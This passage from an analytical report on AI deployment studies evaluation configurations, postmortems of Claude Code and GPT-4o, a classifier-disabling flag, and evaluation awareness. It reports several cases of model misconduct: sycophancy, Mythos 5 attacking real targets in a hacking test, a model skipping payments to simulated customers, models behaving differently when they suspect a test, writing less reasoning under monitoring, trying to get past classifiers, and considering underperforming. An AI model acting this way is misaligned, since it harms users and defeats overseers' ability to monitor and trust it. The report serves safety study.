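| 0.18% (the peak on Bedrock) | 10.04% | 10.9 million | 60 |
| 0.8% (from August 5) | 10.16% | 556,000 | 60 |
| 16% (the worst hour) | 13.2% | 1,570 | 60 |

Halving the share of misrouted requests roughly quadruples the number of requests needed for the comparison across all traffic, because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates. The comparison by server type avoids this, although at a misrouting rate of 0.8%, engineers would have to look through about 7,500 ordinary requests to find 60 misrouted ones.

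A company as large as Anthropic handles enough requests to run the bigger comparison. The harder part is deciding which answers failed and keeping everything else equal. If people ask slightly harder questions on weekdays than on weekends, that alone could move the failure rate by more than 0.16 points. In a before-and-after comparison, this change could look like a fault or hide a real one. Sticky routing adds another problem, because 60 messages from one person's session are much weaker evidence than 60 from 60 people.

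Comparing by server type also requires someone to suspect the servers. Engineers could compare requests by chip, region, software version, prompt length and other attributes, but each comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. If nothing was wrong, 100 independent comparisons at 5% significance would produce about five false alarms. With a stricter threshold that keeps the chance of any false alarm near 5%, each group would need about 140 requests instead of 60. That is still far fewer than 556,000, so recording which part of the system handled each request is very valuable.

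Outsiders don't have those records. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) studies a similar dilution problem. It measures how well several tests detect a compressed version of an open model as that version supplies a growing share of the responses. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that pooling many observations works well for telling one model from another because it averages out variation within a model. Here, an auditor would want to see that variation.

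*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that the probabilities a server assigns to tokens can reveal changes to a model as small as a single step of further training. But only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many model hosts, returned those probabilities. Even a perfect test can detect a server fault only if its requests reach a faulty server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, an auditor would need about 370 requests in separate sessions for a 95% chance of reaching a faulty server at least once.

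### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Seven months after the first postmortem, Anthropic published another, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, about software around the model. Anthropic traced a month of complaints to three product changes and said that the developer API was unaffected. These changes, too, lowered quality, and Anthropic did not report any effect on safety.

| Change | In force (2026) | Models |
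|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 – April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Old reasoning cleared on every turn | March 26 – April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | April 16 – April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default effort to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the product appeared frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but much shorter waits. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the product, but users complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic then made the setting more visible, though most people stayed on medium. In April, Anthropic restored the higher default and called the reduction "the wrong tradeoff". The tests had detected the loss in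 this case, but Anthropic had misjudged how much users would mind it.

The clearing of old reasoning was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made a particular edit. The server also keeps a processed copy of the conversation, called a cache, to reduce the work needed for the next request, and discards it after a period of inactivity. If a user came back after more than an hour, the server would have to reprocess the whole conversation, so Anthropic decided to remove the old reasoning at that point and send less text. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained that reprocessing a 900,000-token conversation could use up a significant part of a user's allowance, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

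After a session had been idle for an hour, a bug made Claude Code remove all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, when it was supposed to remove the old reasoning only once. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even the reasoning from the current task. It kept working, but with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic thinks the bug also used up people's usage allowances faster, because each trimmed request no longer matched the cached copy.

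The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and Anthropic's own staff using the product. Two unrelated changes helped hide it. One was an experiment with message queuing that ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers had trouble reproducing the problem even when they tested the version that customers had. They needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

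Interactions like this are hard to test for because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of flags. Twenty on-off flags can be set in 1,048,576 ways. Testing each flag separately takes only 20 tests, but it can miss a fault that occurs only when one flag is on and another is off. Even covering every pair means checking 190 pairs, each in four states. In this case the tester also had to leave a session idle for an hour and then return to it.

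Anthropic called this last condition a corner case. Willison (2026) had 11 such sessions open when he read the postmortem, and estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones. One programmer's habits don't show how common such use was, but a test session that starts fresh and ends within minutes would never trigger the bug.

Anthropic introduced the length limits with Opus 4.7, which tended to write a lot. A new line in the system prompt instructed the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls, and at most 100 words in a final response unless the task required more detail. Anthropic tested the line internally for several weeks and saw no decline in the evaluations it ran. During the investigation, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and measured the effect with a wider range of tests than before. On one of those tests, Opus 4.6 and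 Opus 4.7 each did 3% worse with the length limits.

A drop that small is easy to miss. If a model's success rate falls from 80% to 77%, detecting the difference reliably takes about 2,900 attempts per version, by the formula above. Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce that number, but an evaluation with a few hundred tasks could still easily show no decline. The result also came from one evaluation among several, so some of the 3% could be chance, although a similar fall in two models makes that less likely. Anthropic lost little by reverting the line at that point.

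Some users were unhappy with how they learned about the changes. InfoQ quoted a commenter who felt it was deceptive to change the system prompt after publishing benchmark results from an older one. Another commenter pointed out that a person working with Claude Code can notice a drop in quality and correct for it, but an automated process may carry the mistake through several more tasks before anyone notices. One Reddit user reported that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had reverted the change, but the user may have been looking at other, older lines about brevity.

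Outside evidence also supported the complaints. Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first toward editing right away. However, session files can't show which of Anthropic's overlapping changes caused the shift.

Anthropic announced several new controls:

- More of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code.
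- Every change to Claude Code's system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, and engineers will keep testing the effect of individual lines.
- New tools will make prompt changes easier to review and audit.
- Instructions written for one model will apply only to that model.
- Any change that might reduce intelligence will get a soak period, broader evaluations and a gradual rollout.
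- Its automated code reviewer will see more of the related code. Given that context, Opus 4.7 found the caching bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

The soak periods apply only if someone recognizes in advance that a change could reduce intelligence. Anthropic intended the caching change to save time and money, so the change might have skipped the extra stages under a narrow reading of the new rule. Running those stages for every change to what the model reads would be safer but slower.

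### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known rollback involved new weights. On April 24, 2025, the company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI said this could raise safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behavior, so it was a failure of alignment as well as quality.

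OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked good alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

Before the release, the three kinds of tests gave different impressions:

- The offline evaluations, which run on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. None of the evaluations OpenAI used for deployment decisions measured sycophancy.
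- In the A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

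A larger A/B test would not have helped OpenAI. Anthropic's evaluations in August 2025 were too noisy to find a small fault, but OpenAI's test measured ratings, which sycophancy tends to raise because people often like agreement. With ten times as many participants, OpenAI would probably have been more confident that they liked the new model. The company had also trained on the same kind of rating, so the training and the test could easily share a bias.

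A longer test with a different measure might have done better. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Flattery that pleases a user at first may annoy or harm them days later. OpenAI completed the rollout to a product with 500 million weekly users in two days, which left little time to observe such delayed effects.

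By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it started rolling back to the earlier version of GPT-4o. The full rollback took about 24 hours, to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Changing the prompt was faster than replacing the model, which makes configuration useful in an emergency even when the fault is in the weights. OpenAI said the new prompt would mitigate much of the negative impact but published no measurements, so it isn't clear how sycophantic the model remained on Monday.

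OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, so it did not announce it in advance, and it later admitted that its release notes lacked detail. It promised to announce even subtle updates, add sycophancy to its deployment evaluations, and give interested users an early test version of some releases. It also promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch. Under the new rules, expert testers' concerns can stop a release even when the A/B results are good.

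### How far the quality faults bear on alignment

Both Anthropic postmortems concern answer quality, as does the failure of the GPT-5 router in August 2025. Neither postmortem shows that Claude became more willing to help with an attack, deceive a user or encourage self-harm, so it would be a mistake to count the faults they describe as alignment failures.

These faults are still relevant to alignment because companies use the same servers, flags and rollout procedures to deliver safe behavior. The server samples the tokens of a refusal from the model's probabilities, as it does for any other answer. If a fault removes the most likely token when that token would have begun a refusal, the model may start to answer a request it would otherwise have declined. Clearing old reasoning could matter if the model in Claude Code had worked out that a folder held someone's only backup, because it would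 still have the user's instructions but not its own conclusion. Anthropic reported no such cases, and the faults were small enough that there may have been none.

A safety fault of the same size would also be harder to find. Suppose a model normally gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of sensitive requests, and a routing error raises this to 1% for the 0.8% of requests it affects. By the same formula, an engineer would need about 3.1 million sensitive requests per group to detect the change in the overall rate. Comparing requests by server type would take roughly 1,060 per group, instead of 60.

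Users are also less likely to report it, as with classifiers that block too little. Anthropic said user reports helped it find the causes in both 2025 and 2026.

### A flag that turned off safety classifiers

At least two faults of this kind did affect safety. One was the Grok failure of July 2025, which xAI traced to an update that activated deprecated instructions. Anthropic disclosed the other in its *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14.

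Anthropic pays outside companies for workers who chat with its models and judge the answers. Its classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic from the platforms these workers used from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with the classifiers, until April 2026. A flag meant only for internal use had switched them off. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The companies vetted the workers, but Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of these companies.

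The flag turned off the logging of suspicious messages too. Nobody could find them later without going back to the original transcripts.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the human users had written in that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 came from *red-teaming*, in which people test a model by trying to get harmful answers from it. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

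Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That conclusion seems reasonable, but it depends heavily on how many harmful transcripts Sonnet 5 missed, and staff read only 92 transcripts themselves. The fault was a safety failure whether or not anyone took advantage of it, because it removed a safeguard.

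Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had rated the risk from its models as very low while the classifiers were still off, because it had not considered the contractor platforms. The company now rates the February risk as low, and said the discovery made it more likely that other similar problems existed without its knowledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought this was the right thing to worry about and was struck by how long such mistakes last. Mowshowitz would now consider it quite likely that someone who claimed to have got past the classifiers had found a route where the classifiers weren't running, rather than a way to fool them.

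On April 6, 2026, the speech-recognition company AssemblyAI made a configuration change that stopped its content-safety checks from working. According to AssemblyAI's *Pre-recorded STT requests that include Content Moderation failing* (2026), every transcription job that had requested the checks then failed, and the company fixed the problem in just under two hours. Engineers say a system *fails closed* when a broken check stops the request. Anthropic's contractor platforms *failed open*, because conversations continued normally without the check. Failing closed is safer. It irritates customers, but they report it immediately.

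In April 2025, OpenAI blamed an unspecified bug after TechCrunch got ChatGPT to write erotica for an account registered to a minor, htxt.co.za reported. Without a stated cause, outsiders can't tell whether the problem was in a flag, a filter or the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 31, 2026, describes new controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. These controls address the same general danger, that a setting intended for one group ends up applying to another.

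A safeguard that is completely off should be much easier to detect than a routing error that affects 0.8% of requests. The red-teamers on the contractor platforms had been sending messages that should have triggered the classifiers, but nothing blocked those messages. The red-teamers were presumably checking how the model answered, not whether a separate system had blocked anything. An automated test that sent a known harmful message through every route, and raised an alarm if nothing blocked it, would probably have found the fault on its first run.

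## Which configuration alignment evaluations test

The red-teamers on Anthropic's contractor platforms tested a model without its classifiers, apparently by accident. Evaluators often omit them on purpose, and whether that makes sense depends on what they want to know.

### Four test targets

An evaluator who sets out to test a model such as Claude has at least four things to choose from.

| Target | What it includes | Question it answers | What it can miss |
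|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | Weights trained to help, without the training that teaches refusals | How much could the model help someone who got past every refusal? | How often the released model refuses |
| Final model without safeguards | The released weights, without classifiers or fallback | How does the model itself tend to behave? | Whatever the surrounding software blocks or breaks |
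| Final model with safeguards | The released weights behind the production classifiers, with any fallback | Do the model and its safeguards together stop misuse? | Effects of the product's own prompt, memory and tools |
| Product | The app or API as customers reach it, including its faults | What happens to the people who use it? | Which part caused a result |

Evaluators use helpful-only models because refusals hide capability. A model that declines every question about pathogens would score zero on a test of whether it could help make one, but that score would not show how much it could help after a successful jailbreak. In June 2026, Anthropic used an early helpful-only version of Mythos 5 for expert red-teaming on chemical and biological weapons, and for trials of how much the model helped teams of scientists. It ran the automated tests related to novel weapons on the final model because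 refusals did not lower those scores. Anthropic expected the two versions to have broadly similar dangerous capabilities but did not compare them directly. Even the helpful-only version sometimes considered refusing or underperforming, though Anthropic thought this happened too rarely to change its conclusions.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) removes safeguards for a similar reason. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off, to find out what they could do for an attacker. In one of these tests, in July 2026, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking exercise, and these actions affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards were off.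 The incident is strong evidence about how the weights behave with powerful tools, but it can't be used to estimate how often Fable 5 would do the same, because the classifiers might have stopped many of those runs.

### What recent system cards test

In the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, Anthropic chose between the two configurations case by case and labeled each choice. It ran the main alignment assessment on Mythos 5 without safeguards and inferred Fable 5's alignment from the results.

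In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic instead set a default. Unless it specified otherwise, every evaluation used the final snapshot and included "safeguards". The word seems to have two meanings in the card. In that passage, Anthropic contrasts the final snapshot with a helpful-only version, so "safeguards" may include the training that teaches refusals. Elsewhere it means classifiers and fallback. The main alignment audit of Opus 5 evidently ran without the classifiers, because Anthropic later repeated it with them as a separate test. A reader who took "safeguards" in the second sense would therefore be wrong about which configuration the main audit tested.

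The model name on a result doesn't always show what was tested. The testing company Andon Labs had Fable 5 run a simulated vending-machine business. None of the requests triggered a fallback, so the evaluation tested only the underlying Mythos 5 model, as Anthropic pointed out in a footnote.

In late 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had become significantly harder to *monitor*, and Google DeepMind acknowledged the same of Gemini 4 Argon, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* ("Can AI now do 'mental arithmetic' and evade monitoring?", 2026). When a model is harder to monitor, an overseer who reads its reasoning or watches its actions is less likely to notice misbehavior. OpenAI also found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. How well a monitor can follow a model therefore depends partly on what the prompt tells the model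 about the monitor, and a score for the model should include that detail.

Comparisons between companies usually need a common setup, which makes it hard to test each company's product as its customers use it. Petri, an open-source audit tool, runs the same 173 scenarios on models from different developers and simulates all the users and tools. Its scores are therefore comparable, but they don't measure how the models behave in the companies' own products.

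### Alignment results with safeguards on

Anthropic's main alignment test is an automated audit. An *investigator* model writes the system prompt, plays the user and invents or operates tools, while the model under test responds. A *judge* model then scores the transcripts from 1 to 10 on several dozen dimensions. Mythos 5 went through about 2,900 of these investigations and was about as susceptible to misuse overall as Opus 4.8.

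The main audit tested the bare model. To partly address this, Anthropic then ran a smaller audit with the safeguards on. It placed Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 behind the misuse classifiers that were in production in early June and ran about 440 investigations on each. These covered only misuse and limited the investigator to 50 actions. Fable 5 appeared less susceptible to misuse than the other two. In more than half of its transcripts, at least one request fell back to Opus.

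The result supports the claim that the safeguards make Fable 5 safer against misuse, but it is a little surprising. If Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 are about equally likely to help with misuse, passing requests from one to the other shouldn't make the system much less likely to help. Perhaps the switch interrupts an attack that the investigator has been building over several messages. The two audits also used different scenarios and limits, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Because the smaller audit covered only misuse, the claim that Fable 5 is about as honest as Mythos 5 is still inferred from their shared weights.

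Six weeks later, the same kind of test on Opus 5 gave the opposite result. Anthropic ran about 1,000 investigations with the classifiers and fallback on, and the system scored worse on several dimensions than Opus 5 alone. Opus 5 was one of Anthropic's most aligned models, and its fallback, Opus 4.8, was slightly less aligned. On "disallowed cyberoffense", the system scored worse than Opus 5 alone but better than previously released models.

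Anthropic nevertheless believes that the whole system is safer, because Opus 4.8 is less capable and its help is less useful to an attacker. Suppose Opus 5 would help with 1 in 1,000 harmful requests and Opus 4.8 with 2 in 1,000. Falling back to Opus 4.8 would reduce the expected damage by a third if help from Opus 5 does three times as much damage, but increase it by a third if help from Opus 5 does only one and a half times as much. The audit can't be used to tell which case applies, because at such low scores it mostly measures willingness to help. Anthropic's separate hacking tests show that Opus 5 is more capable than Opus 4.8, so its conclusion is plausible for cyberattacks. The argument doesn't work for behavior such as telling a user that an unfinished task is done, where a less capable model can mislead the user just as well, although the overall loss was small.

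Neither audit tested the product, because the investigator wrote the system prompts. The scores with and without the claude.ai prompt showed that this prompt can make a large difference.

### Capability scores and safety claims

Someone who wants to know what a model is capable of usually wants to know what it can do in the best system that anyone could build around it. Evaluators therefore try different prompts, tools and levels of reasoning effort and may report the best result. If S(*w*, *c*) is the success rate of weights *w* under configuration *c*, then

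capability of *w* = the maximum of S(*w*, *c*) over every *c* that someone could build.

Nobody can test every configuration, so apart from chance, a measured score is a lower bound on what the model can do. Better tools can raise the score later even if the weights stay the same. It therefore makes sense for AISI to give a model internet access and turn off its filters when studying dangerous capabilities. What a model can do without filters also matters if someone steals the weights, since the thief wouldn't have to run Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic thinks a determined, well-resourced state attacker could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for instance through theft.

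A claim that a product is safe concerns H(*w*, *c*), the share of harmful answers, at the configurations the product uses. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 0.1%, 0.5% and 4% of requests under three different system prompts. The lowest figure shows that someone can build a fairly safe product on the model, but customers of the product with the third prompt still face the 4% rate. The highest figure matters most to a developer deciding whether to offer the model through an API, because an attacker can choose the prompt.

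An evaluator can reasonably report the best score from several configurations when measuring capability, but doing the same for safety would mislead readers.

### Pure and practical scores for Fable 5

In June 2026, outside evaluators had to decide how to treat Fable 5's fallbacks. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, distinguishes "pure" scoring, which tries to measure Fable 5 without any influence from Opus 4.8, from "practical" scoring, which includes refusals and fallbacks. These were capability tests, but safety evaluators have to make the same choice.

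Let *q* be the share of tasks that a classifier flags, *a* the success rate on the other tasks, and *b* the fallback model's success rate on the flagged tasks.

| Treatment of flagged tasks | Score | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | *a* | Fable 5 on the tasks it may do |
| Count them as failures | (1 − *q*)*a* | A developer's program with no fallback |
| Accept the fallback model's answer | (1 − *q*)*a* + *qb* | The Claude apps |

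The company Vals AI published scores for Fable 5 both with fallback answers to flagged tasks and with refusals counted as failures. On its overall index, which covers economically useful tasks, Fable 5 scored 75.14% with fallback and 74.92% without. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 93.18% with fallback and 55.56% without, which moved it from second place to 94th. If both GPQA scores come from the same run, the classifiers must have flagged at least 37.6% of the questions. Both scores are valid, because a student using the Claude app would have got results close to the first, and a developer who had not turned on fallback would have got results close to the second.

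Artificial Analysis, another testing firm, accepted the fallback answers, which occurred on about 8% of the tasks in its index. Fable 5 ranked first, but the score is for a system in which Opus 4.8 did some of the work.

On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. It passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that switched to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If 35% of tasks had switched, the overall rate should have been about 21.0% rather than 22.0%, so the evaluators may have counted some refused tasks differently. They had to search for the switches because Claude Code recorded them in a separate log rather than in the answer.

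A pure score leaves out biology and cybersecurity tasks, so the remaining tasks may be easier or harder than the full set. Agents' Last Exam addresses this by comparing models on both the untouched tasks and the full set. Practical scores go out of date more quickly. For example, when Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier in August, the June scores for science questions no longer described the product.

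Data storage rules can affect which evaluation results exist. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, did not test Fable 5. It declined to run its verified evaluations because Anthropic would keep the private questions for 30 days.

In a safety test, refusing a harmful request counts as a success. If a company leaves flagged tasks out of its capability score but measures misuse resistance with the classifiers on, it combines the best results of two different systems. Readers need both scores from the same configuration to see how much the classifiers reduce capability.

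### The same scaffold on different models

A *scaffold* is the set of prompts, tools and control software that a developer builds around a model for a particular kind of task. In their May 2026 stress test, Vishwarupe and colleagues found reason to doubt that testing a scaffold on a single model is enough to justify using it with others.

Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout each answered 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four system prompts, producing 60 transcripts per model. One prompt set up an ordinary chatbot. The other three told the model to ask for missing information first, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to state its confidence and assumptions and suggest ways to check the answer. Two people who did not know which prompt was used scored each transcript from 0 to 2 for how well it helped the user check the answer.

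On questions that left out important details, Claude's average score rose from 0.42 to 2.00, the maximum, with the prompt about checking. GPT-4o averaged 0.33 under all four prompts. Llama did best under the ordinary chatbot prompt.

The experiment was small, with only 12 such transcripts for each combination of model and prompt, and it measured help with checking rather than harm. The flat result for GPT-4o is also somewhat suspect, because the same paper shows GPT-4o following the prompt about checking very well in an illustrative conversation outside the experiment. The difference could come from the questions, the settings or a mistake in how the experiment delivered the prompt. Even so, Claude's large improvement is convincing, though Llama's different pattern is a reason not to expect the same improvement elsewhere.

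A much larger study measured properties closer to safety. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran 60,112 scored evaluations on six models, using tests of bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusal and sycophancy. The models answered either directly or through one of three scaffolds:

- *ReAct* has the model alternate between reasoning and actions.
- A *multi-agent* scaffold has several copies of a model work on the question.
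- *Map-reduce* splits the question into parts, gives them to separate workers and combines their answers.

On average across models and tests, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the safety score by only 0.8 percentage points. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one additional bad answer in every 14. These averages include opposite effects on different models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

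Much of this effect may have come from how the study measured safety. When the map-reduce scaffold split a multiple-choice question, it usually dropped the answer options, so the workers saw an open-ended question. Gringras found that changing the format alone of otherwise identical questions could move scores by about 5 to 20 points, partly because the two formats need different scoring methods. A lower score under map-reduce therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model had become less safe.

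The scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark, so there is a reasonable case for finding good tests before worrying about scaffolds. However, a company that deploys Opus 4.6 in a map-reduce scaffold still needs to know how that combination behaves, and a small average effect across six models won't reveal a problem with it.

A bare model's score can be too high or too low for the deployed product, and the evaluator won't know which without testing the product. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest that evidence about a model alone gives an upper bound on how well a deployed system will do. This doesn't always hold, because a system prompt or classifier can make a system safer than its bare model, as the claude.ai prompt did in conversations about self-harm.

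### When models recognize a test

Testing the right configuration doesn't help much if the model behaves differently because it has worked out that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) described this and related problems for oversight. 凤凰网 reported that in 96% of runs of one pre-deployment test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

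The 96% is the share of runs in which the model considered the possibility that it was in a test. It doesn't show that the model concluded this each time, or that it changed its behavior as a result. The figure also comes from a single test, so it isn't an estimate of how often the model considers this possibility when people use it.

Anthropic's own measure for Mythos 5.2 is stricter. Investigators use tools that read the model's internal state, and a judge looks for signs that awareness of a test affected a concrete choice. The model met this standard in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The blogger cheema (2026) complained in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behavior. This gap is serious because, if models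 behave better when they suspect a test, the published scores are too optimistic, and a rise from 32% to 43% could make a new model look better aligned than it is.

The bias can also go the other way, because a model may misbehave when it thinks it is in a simulation. In the vending-machine simulation, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because the customers were simulated. During AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 was attacking real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often decided on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that it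 is in a simulation. Good behavior deserves less trust, because a model that suspects a test may be behaving well only because it thinks it is being evaluated.

A natural response is to make the test look more like production. AISI tried this with Anthropic and other collaborators when testing whether a model would sabotage AI safety research. The table combines AISI's results from the June and July cards. The continuation test starts the model partway through an act of sabotage. In the last row, a model compares real deployment data with a synthetic copy and has to pick the real one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

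| Measure | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions being tested, ordinary test | 0% | 9.8% |
| Mentions being tested, continuation test | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| Tells real data from a copy when asked | 88% | 95% |

AISI said models mentioned being tested at low rates mainly because its new methods made the tests realistic. But in June it found that these methods barely reduced the models' ability to tell tests from real use when asked. Realism seems to make models mention tests less often without making them unable to recognize one. Nobody knows how often they notice a test without mentioning it.

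Production-like configurations also can't solve the whole problem, because the request itself can help reveal a test. An evaluator can copy *c* exactly, but *x* still contains a rare opportunity to do something terrible. Suppose a company serves a billion conversations, of which one in a million contains a chance to sabotage safety research, and it also runs 9,000 test conversations about such sabotage. A model that sees such a chance and guesses it is being tested would be right nine times out of ten, even if every test perfectly matched the real product. To change those odds, the company would have to run fewer tests of this kind or use tests that resemble more common situations.

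Records of actual use avoid the problem of models recognizing tests. Anthropic monitored Opus 5 while its own staff used it and caught the model trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Staff may use the model differently from customers, and monitoring can miss misbehavior. The records are still a useful check on the audits, because monitoring would probably have caught more misbehavior if the model behaved much worse in use than in tests.

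### Changing one layer at a time

An evaluator can find out how the parts of a system affect safety by keeping the weights fixed and changing one layer of the configuration at a time, such as the system prompt. A sensible baseline is the configuration that most customers get. The evaluator runs a set of test conversations on the baseline and repeats the same set after each change. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a similar protocol with fixed weights and a few standard scaffolds. The graders shouldn't know which configuration produced an answer, and the format of the questions has to stay the same, given how much it affected Gringras's scores.

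Evaluators also need to rerun the baseline each time instead of reusing an old result. In June, AISI reported that Mythos Preview partly refused to help with safety research in 14.6% of cases. In July, the figure was 7.7%. AISI used the release version both times, so the weights presumably had not changed. Chance or some change in the test could explain the difference, and an evaluator who compared results from a new prompt with an old baseline could mistake either for an effect of the prompt.

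As with feature flags, changing one layer at a time misses interactions between layers. The companion app described earlier, which combines safety instructions with mood mirroring, is an example. The numbers here are invented.

| Configuration | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 8% |
| Safety instructions only | 2% |
| Mood mirroring only | 10% |
| Both | 9% |

Alone, the safety instructions reduce harmful answers by 6 percentage points and mood mirroring adds 2. If the effects simply added up, the app with both would give harmful answers 4% of the time. It gives them 9% of the time, so the interaction is 5 points:

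*I* = H(both) − H(first only) − H(second only) + H(baseline) = 9 − 2 − 10 + 8 = 5.

A developer who tested the two changes separately would have expected a much safer app.

Testing pairs is feasible but takes many conversations. Six layers with two settings each give 64 possible configurations, of which the evaluator needs 22 (the baseline, the six single changes and the 15 pairs). Detecting an interaction like the one above with the usual 80% power takes about 830 independent conversations in each configuration, or around 18,000 in all. That is roughly six times the number of investigations in Anthropic's audit of Opus 5, which had about 3,200. Detecting an interaction of 1 point instead of 5 would take about 25 times as many conversations, so even a careful study will miss small interactions.

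Most companies would want to start with the pairs of layers most likely to cause trouble. The system prompt and the fallback model are one such pair, because a company may write its safety instructions for the main model, and the stress test suggests that another model could respond to them quite differently. Tools and classifiers are another, because a harmful request can arrive in a file or a search result instead of the user's message. These tests would still miss an interaction among three layers, as Anthropic's engineers nearly missed the caching bug in Claude Code.

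The last step is to run the same conversations through the product, from ordinary accounts on each surface, and to record which model answered. If the product's rate of harmful answers differs from the test configuration's by more than chance would explain, the test setup has left something out, perhaps a routing fault, an unpublished block of prompt text, or a flag set for another purpose.

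## Whether a published evaluation can be matched to the system in use

A company that tests its own product can look up which model answered each message and which prompt and classifiers were active. Outsiders usually can't, so a customer or regulator who reads a safety score has to trust that it describes the system in use.

In a criminal case, the chain of custody is the record showing that the evidence in court is what the police collected. For an AI system, *chain of custody* means evidence linking the artifact tested in a safety evaluation to the one now being served. It needs three links:

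- The evaluation names the exact snapshot that the company tested.
- Each answer comes with an identifier for the snapshot that produced it, and outsiders can check that the identifier is true.
- A record shows which system prompt, classifiers and usage policy applied during the test, and which apply now.

The first two links concern the weights *w*, and the third mostly concerns the configuration *c*. Without the third link, a reader may know that a company measured H(*w*, *c*₀) on the right weights but not know how close *c*₀ is to the configuration they get.

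### What companies publish

Abraham and Bucknall looked for these links at nine developers with public APIs and seven hosting companies. Their *Silent Updates Scorecard* has 29 questions for developers, about topics such as version names, changelogs and safety evaluations, and four more for hosts. One author scored every company, and the other then checked whether the evidence supported each score. When every company scored zero on a question, both authors searched for counterexamples.

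| What an outsider can find | Developers |
|---|---|
| API model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
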